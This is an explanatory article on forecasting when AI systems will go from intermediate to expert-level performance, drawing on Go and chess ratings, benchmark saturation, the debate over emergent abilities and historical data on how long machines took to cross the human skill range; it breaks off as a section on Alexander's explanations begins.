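# Forecasting when AI systems will reach expert-level performance from intermediate skill

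## What intermediate skill and expert level mean, and how they are measured

AI systems often go through a stage where they do a task better than a human beginner but worse than a human expert. Forecasting when that stage will end means using systems' current abilities and past rate of improvement to estimate when one will match skilled professionals, or the best human alive. The board game Go is a well-documented example.

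On 17 March 2012 Zen, then the strongest Go program, played two games against Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese professional of the highest rank. In Go the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Zen won by 11 points with five extra stones and by 20 points with four, according to the Nihon Ki-in (2012), Japan's Go association. O Meien, another top-ranked professional, thought Zen might be as good as a strong 6-dan amateur, which is close to the top of the amateur scale. But the list of games between people and programs at computer-go.info shows no professional losing to a program on even terms on the full 19×19 board until October 2015.

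When Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, the remaining gap did not look large. But Zen had won partly by avoiding fights, and a smaller handicap would force programs into riskier play, so the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) left open whether they would keep improving steadily. Anyone making a forecast at the time also had to decide which event would count as reaching expert level.

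### Four thresholds

Intermediate skill is performance above a human beginner and below a human expert on the same task. The human range is the whole span from the beginner to the best human. In Go, as Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, lays it out, that span runs from the beginner's rank of 30 kyu to the top professional rank of 9 dan. Expert level is performance equal to that of skilled professionals, and the phrase stays ambiguous until the forecaster adds which professionals. Forecasts often confuse four events:

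- The system beats a typical professional.
- The system beats the best human once.
- The system is reliably better than the best human.
- The system does the expert's whole job.

Years can separate a system's first win over the best human from the point when it is reliably the better player. A single win may be due largely to luck, or to the opponent never having seen the system play. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but Grace points out that this alone did not make AlphaGo the better player. If two players were equally strong, a given one of them would win all three games one time in eight.

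How well a program does against people also depends on how familiar they are with it. Computer-go.info reports that in 1995 two trainee professionals gave the program HandTalk a 13-stone head start and lost. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a far weaker amateur, gave it 20 stones and won, after studying its weaknesses over many games. He may have played a weaker commercial version, and the site adds that later programs are harder to exploit because their play includes some randomness. Still, "reliably better" should mean better over many games, against people who have had time to prepare.

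Measuring playing strength does not test whether a system can do a professional's whole job. In 2015 the Go professional Hajin Lee lost to the program AyaMC, which had a five-stone head start, while giving live commentary on the game. Commentary is part of what Go professionals do, and AyaMC could not have provided it at any playing strength. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that tests of separate abilities do not replace an end-to-end trial of a system in the actual work.

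### Ratings and handicaps

Chess has the best-known scale of playing strength, the Elo rating. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning, and it gives the score that a player should expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Suppose a player rated 2600 meets one rated 2400. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76 per game. After an event, a player's rating rises if the actual score was higher than the sum of the expected scores, and falls if it was lower.

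Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that, on the international chess scale, players call someone rated 2200 or higher a master, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and only 11 people had ever passed 2800 when he wrote. "Expert level in chess" could therefore mean 2500 or something above 2800, a difference of more than 300 points, unless the forecaster specifies which.

A program can have a good chance of beating the best human once without being able to do so reliably. Under the formula, a program rated 200 points below the best human should win about 24 games in 100 if there are no draws. This gives it a 56% chance of winning at least one game in a three-game match.

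Because rating differences add up, they can also be used to compare players who have never met. A later version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the May 2017 version, which had played Ke Jie. That corresponds to a gap of about 363 points, the same as the gap between Ke Jie and a player who scores only 11% against him. Grace therefore infers that if the May 2017 version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later one would win more than half. This assumes that an advantage in games between programs carries over to games against people, and the HandTalk story gives some reason to doubt that. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a list based only on games between programs does not show how they compare with humans.

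Go players traditionally measure skill in ranks. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then go up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 3-dan who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart. Ranks also differ between countries and online servers. For example, Zen was 5 dan on the server KGS when O Meien compared it to a strong 6-dan in Japan.

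The handicap at which two Go players win equally often measures the gap between them in stones. A couple of games give only a rough estimate of it. For example, Zen beat Takemiya by more points with four stones than with five, and in June 2012 it beat one professional and lost to another, both times with four stones.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

Most tasks have no rating list. Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Nobody can tell where a score of 70% falls in the human range until people have done the same tasks, and their result is called the human baseline.

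Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose giving people and the AI system the same instructions, answer format and tools, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. The result depends on which people are tested. They propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier framework from the same company, compares systems with skilled adults instead. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, "competent" starts at the 50th percentile of that group, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. A 6-dan amateur at Go would beat nearly everyone in a sample of ordinary adults but lose to most professionals, so the same playing strength could be rated almost superhuman or intermediate, depending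 on the comparison group.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a reader needs to judge a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences from the test that the model took. Even a careful baseline is a poor guide to the best human's performance, because any practical sample is unlikely to include that person and, as Burnell and colleagues note, the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. Chess and Go are unusual because their player rankings identify the best player.

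Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the point at which scores lie so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest level that models appear able to reach. Their index of the first condition compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical error of that gap:

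index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

For example, two models might score 92% and 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. The standard error of the difference is then about 4 percentage points, so the scores are 0.49 standard errors apart and the index is 0.78, which they class as high. With all 10,000 questions, the scores would be nearly five standard errors apart and the index would be close to zero.

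By this measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks show saturation, though the exact share is somewhat uncertain. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full question count, the benchmarks' ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band.

Saturation is different from reaching human level. Models can pass the human baseline and still have clearly different scores. Their scores can also cluster far below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and then spread out again when a new method arrives. Saturation is a practical problem for forecasters because developers stop reporting scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, several leading models have scored above 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MMLU score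 reported for newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though developers can have other reasons for leaving a test out.

### Forecasts, trends and jumps

A forecast can give a date with a probability, such as "a 50% chance that a program beats a professional on even terms by the end of 2018", or a score by a date, such as "the best program will need only two stones against a professional in 2014". Either way, it must be clear enough that nobody can dispute afterwards whether the event happened, as they could with "computers will master Go".

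Some forecasts rest on human judgement, and the people with the strongest record are those the psychologist Philip Tetlock named superforecasters. His team recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The volunteers gave probabilities from 0 to 100% for political and economic events, and the team moved the most accurate 2% into elite groups. These forecasters were on average almost 30% more accurate than career intelligence officers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that they stayed accurate two years in a row, which would not be expected if they had just been lucky. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment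 Project* notes that the questions looked only months to a year ahead, so this record does not show how well the same people would do on a technical question with a ten-year horizon.

Trend extrapolation relies less on judgement. The forecaster collects the best result at each past date, fits a line or curve, and extends it until it crosses the expert's level. This fails if progress jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, expresses the size of a jump in years. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

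How many years a jump puts a technology ahead of its earlier trend depends on the curve used to fit that trend. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. Both figures come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of 38 technological trends. The investigators had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

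Ten years is also a high threshold for forecasting AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no ten-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, but it does find a four-year jump in 2008. Someone who expected a program to reach a given level in five years would have been badly wrong after a jump like that.

### Distance divided by rate

Extending a straight trend to the expert's level amounts to a division:

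time to expert level = remaining distance / rate of progress

Dividing the gap to expert level by the yearly rate of progress works when both are measured on a scale where a year of work adds about the same amount at the bottom of the human range as at the top. The Go program Zen was about four stones weaker than Takemiya in 2012. If programs gained one stone a year, they would reach his level in 2016. At half a stone a year, they would reach it in 2020.

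A forecaster can misjudge either the distance or the rate. The four-stone estimate came from two games against one professional, Takemiya, and the best player of 2012 was stronger than him, so the distance to the best human was larger. The rate comes from past results, and it may have depended on a new method whose gains have mostly been made already, or on hardware improvements that will slow. If the observer of 2012 had allowed for a distance of three to six stones and a rate of half a stone to one and a half stones a year, the forecast would have ranged from two to twelve years.

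Errors in the two terms can also cancel. A gap of six stones closing at one and a half stones a year gives the same date as a gap of four stones closing at one a year, so an accurate forecast is only weak evidence that the forecaster measured either the gap or the rate correctly.

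## Why steady improvement can look like no progress and then a leap

A chess program that gains the same number of rating points every year loses almost every game against a fixed opponent for years, goes through a shorter period in which either side may win, and then wins almost every game. The rating measures underlying ability, which people infer from results and which can rise steadily while the results against that opponent hardly change.

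The Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected score. The table shows this score for a program that gains 50 points a year while its opponent's strength stays the same.

| Program's rating minus opponent's | Years from equality | Expected score | Gain over the previous year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 16 before | 1.0% | 0.25 |
| −400 | 8 before | 9.1% | 2.1 |
| −200 | 4 before | 24.0% | 4.9 |
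| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 7.1 |
| +200 | 4 after | 76.0% | 5.6 |
| +400 | 8 after | 90.9% | 2.7 |

The program's expected score follows an S-shaped curve over time. Gaining fifty rating points a year multiplies its odds, the ratio of points won to points lost, by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, at any skill level. When the odds are 1 to 100, this raises the score from about 1% to 1.3% in a year, which is hard to notice. When the odds are even, it raises the score from 50% to 57%. At 10 to 1, the curve flattens again because there are few points left to win.

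A straight-line forecast of the score is therefore far too pessimistic early on. At a gap of 800 points, the score rose by a quarter of a percentage point in the last year. At that pace the program would take about 200 years to reach 50%, but it actually takes 16. At a gap of 400 points, the forecast is 19 years and the actual time is 8. The forecast is nearly right only late, at a gap of 200 points, when it is 5 years and the actual time is 4.

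### Jones's grandmasters

The AI researcher Andy Jones made this point with chess in his post *Horses* (December 2025). Chess engines, he wrote, gained about 50 Elo a year, and over ten years grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against engines to losing 90%.

These two figures are inconsistent. An expected score of 10% corresponds to a gap of about 382 points, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate adds 500 points, which would raise the engine's score from about 19% to 81% if it started 250 points below its opponent and ended 250 above. Draws make the mismatch worse, because a player who wins 90% of all games scores more than 90% if any of the rest are draws.

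Progress may have been faster than 50 points a year in the decade that Jones had in mind. AI Impacts found a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress, or about 200 extra points at his rate. A decade containing that jump would have covered about 700 points, enough to take an engine from 12% to 88%, which is close to his description. In that case, the change took only a decade because of a break in the trend, and not through steady progress alone.

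Jones's main point still holds after the correction. If an engine starts 800 rating points behind a grandmaster and gains a constant 50 points a year, its score against him rises by only 8 percentage points in the first eight years, then by 41 in the next eight. Judging by his own results, the grandmaster would see very little progress and then a great deal. However, the ten-year figure is not a reliable rule of thumb. For a professional who still wins 90% of the time, it suggests equality in five years, while the stated rate gives seven and a half.

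### Tasks with many steps

Steady improvement can also look like no progress and then a leap when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. If developers halve the error rate every year, starting from 10% per step, the success rate on the whole task will rise from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% in successive years.

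In the first of those years, the system would probably fail every task in a test of 100 such tasks (about a 60% chance). Yet it would complete a five-step task 59% of the time. An observer could therefore judge the same system incapable or mediocre, depending on the length of the task they saw.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* applies this idea to whole projects. A weaker programmer might plan twice as many steps and take twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. The gap can be even larger on large projects, which have more than two such levels. The essay suggests that this may help explain why OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) easily did things that its predecessor GPT-2 could not do at all. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. The arithmetic also assumes that one mistake ruins the task. If a system notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its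 success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 8%, even though it initially makes as many mistakes as before.

### Tests whose items are alike

How quickly a benchmark score rises also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Each item can be treated as an opponent with a rating, and the Elo formula then gives the probability that a system solves it. If every item has the same rating, the benchmark behaves like the single chess opponent in the table, and a system must gain 763 points to go from a score of 10% to 90%.

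Suppose a second benchmark has a fifth of its items at each of five difficulty levels, 400 points apart, with the middle level as hard as the items in the first benchmark. As a system improves from 200 points below that middle level to 200 above it, its score rises from 24% to 76% on the uniform benchmark, but only from 40% to 60% on the mixed one. Going from 10% to 90% on the mixed benchmark takes about 1,700 points, or 34 years at 50 points a year, compared with 15 years on the uniform one.

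The same system improves at the same rate in both cases. A forecaster who sees one benchmark rise sharply while another rises slowly should therefore check what each contains before concluding that AI has suddenly become good at the first one's subject. The mixed benchmark is more useful for forecasting because it starts to rise earlier and takes longer to saturate.

Steady improvement looks most like a leap when a test's items are identical and luck doesn't affect the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size, and a test that records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, although nothing in the model changes abruptly there.

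### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether arithmetic of this kind explains the leaps seen in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

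GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication problems until training used about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until about 10^23. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

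A lack of measured progress can mislead experts. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a model understands words in context. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the main changes they had proposed, and it scored well above chance.

Wei and colleagues themselves noted that requiring an exact match on a long answer can hide gradual gains. On six of the tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answer was already rising while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

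In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring was the main cause. Their model starts from the prediction error on each token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a group of digits. Researchers measure this error as a loss, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so if an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right,

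accuracy ≈ exp(−loss × L)

For a five-token answer, a loss of 1 gives an accuracy of 0.7%, a loss of 0.5 gives 8%, and a loss of 0.25 gives 29%. As the loss falls, the average number of wrong tokens drops from 3.2 to 2.0 to 1.1, with no leap. The formula treats the tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but close enough to reproduce the published curves.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent leaps depend on how answers are scored. It used four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When each answer was marked right or wrong, performance on answers of four or five digits leapt at the largest size. When the same answers were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance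 improved gradually with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, so their earlier scores of zero came partly from tests too short to detect a low success rate.

Many of the claimed leaps had appeared on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of those leaps occurred under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. For LaMDA, jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities. Researchers also produced leaps on purpose in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, for instance by giving credit only if a network classified several images in a row correctly.

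A gap in the range of model sizes can also make progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), quotes an earlier result on three-digit addition, in which accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. They call the contrast with the smooth fall in loss stark. If we treat the test as a chess opponent, these scores place the models about 800 rating points below it, 420 below it and 240 above it. The first improvement, of about 370 points, came from roughly one doubling in size, and the second, of about 665 points, from nearly four. Progress per doubling had therefore slowed, if anything, although an accuracy of 1% is too rough a measurement to rely on heavily. The improvement looked like a leap largely because there was no model between 13 and 175 billion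 parameters.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps are a mirage, and some of their objections are good. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the answer is off by 7,000 even though only one digit is wrong, so scoring by the number of edits needed may reward something other than arithmetic. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. This second objection matters to anyone who wants to know when a system becomes useful, though it does not show that the rise was unpredictable.

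Another of their objections is weaker. They cite a jump in French–English translation that still appears under continuous scoring, but that scoring used BLEU, which compares word sequences with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues classify BLEU as a sharp measure too, and in their simulations it drops steeply when errors per token rise slightly.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

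Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found better evidence for real jumps by training their own models. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, they also measured the probability that the models gave the correct answer, and found the same threshold.

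After the threshold, however, scores climbed gradually, so the curve shows a bend more than a leap. A forecaster tracking these four tests would have had no trend to extrapolate until loss fell to 2.2, but would have had a usable one soon afterwards. The 2.2 figure depends on the text used and how it was split into tokens, so it does not carry over to other models.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chance differences between training runs can make steady improvement look like a leap. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models per task. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most runs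 either largely succeeded or failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but a plot of one run per size could have shown either a sudden leap or a smooth climb, depending on chance.

The split remained when answers were scored on a continuous measure, the worst prediction error on any token in the answer. It also appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters, in an experiment that randomly reset part of the model's last layers and retrained it on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times. One group of the resulting models scored near zero because they had not relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer, while the other did at least as well as guessing. A model three times the size never fell into the first group. The split therefore concerned the answer format more than the knowledge that MMLU is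 meant to test.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of these leaps. They followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two saved copies of the model as the model learned which earlier words to attend to. The timing of the jump varied between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it could immediately do most of the task.

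Progress looks much smoother across many models. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that examined two sets of public models (1,186 and 4,569) on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. This is consistent with the findings on single runs, because if each model acquires an ability abruptly but at a different size or time, the average over thousands of models will still rise smoothly.

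The two sides are now fairly close. Schaeffer and colleagues never ruled out real jumps, and wrote that some claimed jumps appeared to come from the scoring. Berti and colleagues accept that continuous scoring smooths out some jumps, but find that others persist. The strongest evidence for real jumps comes from small models and simple skills, because training hundreds of large models to see how they vary is too expensive. No one knows how often a leading model acquires an important ability in a sudden jump.

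The dispute over apparent leaps matters less than its fame suggests when a forecast starts from intermediate skill. Nearly all of it concerns how models rise above the level of guessing. A system that performs like a middling human has already done so, and its results help forecasters estimate how fast it is improving. The exception is expert work that requires many steps in sequence, where a system can be middling at every step and still score close to zero on the whole task. Researchers have methods for finding early signals on such tasks, and statistical models that infer underlying ability from many benchmarks at once.

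### Whether the scale has to be natural

All of this assumes that Elo, or a similar scale, measures the real quantity and that the percentage score distorts it. One can object that no scale is more real than another. The computer scientist Edward Felten encountered this objection in 2018, after he cited the linear growth of chess ratings as evidence that exponential growth in computing power produces less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers replied that linear growth in Elo is "really" exponential growth in quality.

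In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten conceded that the same progress can be a straight line on one rating scale and an exponential curve on another. He defined a second rating, "ExpElo", by exponentiating the Elo chess rating. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, and the predictions are identical. He still preferred Elo as the more natural measure, because chess officials had adopted it long before the argument about AI and the US federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it, 200 points apart.

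A reader, Sami Liedes, went further, arguing that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any number attached to that ranking is arbitrary and its growth rate shows nothing about general trends. Felten agreed that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Another reader doubted even that, asking whether a student who gets 75% on a mathematics test is 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 50%.

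Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. This seems to be a valid objection to sweeping claims that progress is one or the other, but it matters little for forecasting when a program will reach a given player's level. Suppose a program is rated 2000 on the Elo scale, the best human is rated 2800, and the program gains 50 points a year. It will catch up in 800/50 = 16 years. If we instead measure skill as ten to the power of Elo/400, the human's rating is 100 times the program's, and the program's rating grows by a factor of 1.33 a year, so it still takes 16 years to catch up. The two forecasts agree as long as the forecaster extends a straight line on the first scale and an exponential curve on the second.

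So a forecaster can use any scale of chess skill on which past progress was regular and the expert's position is known, even if it isn't the true scale. A forecaster who knows only the order of skill levels can always stretch the scale until a program's history forms a straight line, but this doesn't determine how far to stretch the part above the program's current level, and the forecast depends entirely on that part. Elo avoids this problem because thousands of games between strong humans have already fixed what the distance from 2000 to 2800 means, however programs progressed to 2000.

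A steady trend can still end. Felten expected chess ratings to level off within a few years, because no program can do better than perfect play. He cited an estimate, based on Ken Regan's research into the errors of chess programs, that perfect play would be rated around 3600, when the best programs were already at 3400 to 3500. That ceiling is so far above the best human player's rating that it could not have delayed the date when programs overtook him. On a written test, however, the ceiling may be just above expert scores. If a typical professional answers 95% of the questions correctly, a system whose skill improves at a constant rate will gain fewer and fewer percentage points as it approaches that level, and a straight line through its intermediate scores will give a date that is too early.

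## How far it is from a competent human to the best one

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known argument in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the distance from an ordinary person to the best human is tiny. He drew intelligence as a line that included a mouse, a chimpanzee and humans, with a great deal of room on the right for minds far beyond any human. The "village idiot" and Einstein are almost in the same place on this line, though people tend to picture them as its two ends. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come from a few minor genetic differences.

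The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky replied mostly that much greater minds are possible. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the possibility of greater minds doesn't affect how far Einstein is above other people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought building a machine as smart as the village idiot would be harder than improving that machine until it surpassed every human. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with hypothetical dates in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level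 the next day.

The weak step in the argument is inferring a short time from similar brains. That inference holds only if the work AI developers must do is proportional to the difference between brain designs, and they don't build AI by modifying a chimpanzee's brain. The positions on the line are also guesses. To illustrate gradual progress, the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an invented scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. A machine improving at a constant rate would need almost three times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein (140 points) as from a rat to the village idiot (50 points).

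### How long machines took

Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts chose a beginner's level and a high human level for each task they studied, then looked up when the best program first reached each level.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to high human level | What the high level was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) | best human |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | best human |
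| Draughts | 4 to 5 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) | roughly equal to the best human |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 20 years (1998–2018) | strong professional |
| ImageNet (naming objects in photographs) | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | one trained person |

Progress in computer chess was the reverse of what Yudkowsky's line suggests. The first complete program already played about as well as a beginner, and programs then took half a century to cross the human range. Progress on ImageNet fits the line much better.

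All of these dates have weak points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program with a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957. Moravec apparently gave no source, and another unsourced graph shows a program above 1000 around 1950. The end date is firmer. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, while Garry Kasparov, the top human, was rated 2851. But these ratings come from different pools of players, and IBM's Deep Blue had already won a match against Kasparov in 1997. Whichever dates one accepts, the crossing took decades, between 40 and 56 years.

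For Go, Grace relied on informed guesses about early programs, because they did not play in human tournaments and had no ratings. The 30-year figure is a minimum, since programs had already passed beginners by 1987.

The evidence for draughts is thinner, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) acknowledges. Most of it comes from Wikipedia articles that disagree in places. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and it could reportedly beat novices easily. The program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, but it drew six games against him in 1994 before he withdrew because he had cancer.

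Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship standings. The two dates are for different games, the original StarCraft and its sequel, StarCraft II. AlphaStar also had not surpassed the best players by the end date. Ten months later, Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reported that it could defeat 99.8% of human players.

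The three years for ImageNet cover a much narrower range of people. The test gives a player five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) set the beginner's level at the median of five people, the researchers and a few friends, who scored from 74% to 89%. It set the high level at the better of two people who had studied the categories, with an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody knows how well a person could do after years of practice, because hardly anyone practises this. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as *average* human performance and calls a program superhuman once it makes half as many errors, which took programs another two years.

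A similar problem arises with Atari video games, on which machines seemed to spend very little time at human level. DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human baseline on 57 of them. According to AI Impacts' *Atari early*, the baseline for at least 49 of these games came from professional game testers who had two hours to practise, and a quick online search for a few of the games turned up higher scores. A program can therefore go quickly from below this baseline to above it while the best players are still well ahead.

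AI systems went from the level of a competent human to that of the best one quickly on tasks where the human range was narrow to begin with, and slowly in games that people study for a lifetime. Reaching expert level in a profession will probably be slow too, as it was in those games.

### The part above intermediate skill

A forecaster who starts from intermediate skill needs only the upper part of these crossings. For chess, a rough estimate is possible from the dated ratings. Going from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006 is about 43 points a year. At that rate, reaching Kasparov's 2851 would take

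- 31 years from the rating of an average player (1500)
- 15 years from that of a master (2200)
- 8 years from that of a grandmaster (2500).

If the 1950 program really had a rating of 1000, the rate drops to 34 points a year and the times rise to 40, 19 and 10 years.

These figures come from a straight line drawn between two distant points, and the line is clearly wrong in places. It gives the best program of 1997 a rating of about 2,515, far too low to expect it to win a match against Kasparov. But the figures suggest that chess programs spent a decade or two between master strength and the level of the best human, a large part of the time they took to cross the range of human skill.

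Go programs moved through the upper part of the human skill range faster than the lower part. They took at least 25 years to get from beginner level to around 6 dan, the level of the program Zen in March 2012. From there, they took about three and a half years to beat a professional on even terms and about five to overtake the best player.

Whether progress sped up after 2012 depends on the unit. From 30 kyu to 6 dan is 35 ranks, so programs gained at most about 1.4 ranks a year before 2012. If Zen was four to six stones short of the best human, they gained only about one stone a year after that. But a stone represents a larger difference in strength at the top. One contributor to *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, used European tournament results to estimate that a rank is about 50 Elo points wide around 10 kyu, 100 around 1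 dan and 200 around 7 dan. By that estimate, programs gained roughly 100 Elo points a year before 2012 and 160 to 240 a year afterwards. A forecaster who measured the remaining distance in stones should therefore have expected programs to gain fewer stones a year than before, unless something else changed. In Go, new methods and far more hardware did arrive in those years.

Limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of bets, gives a third estimate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years from the first program that was better than an average player (Loki, 1997) to one that was practically unbeatable (Cepheus, 2015). That is a much higher standard than expert level. Polaris (2007) was the first program to defeat a group of professionals by a statistically convincing margin. If that counts as expert level, the progress from better than average to expert took closer to ten years.

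### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. He then considered several ways to reconcile the two, which lead to different forecasts.

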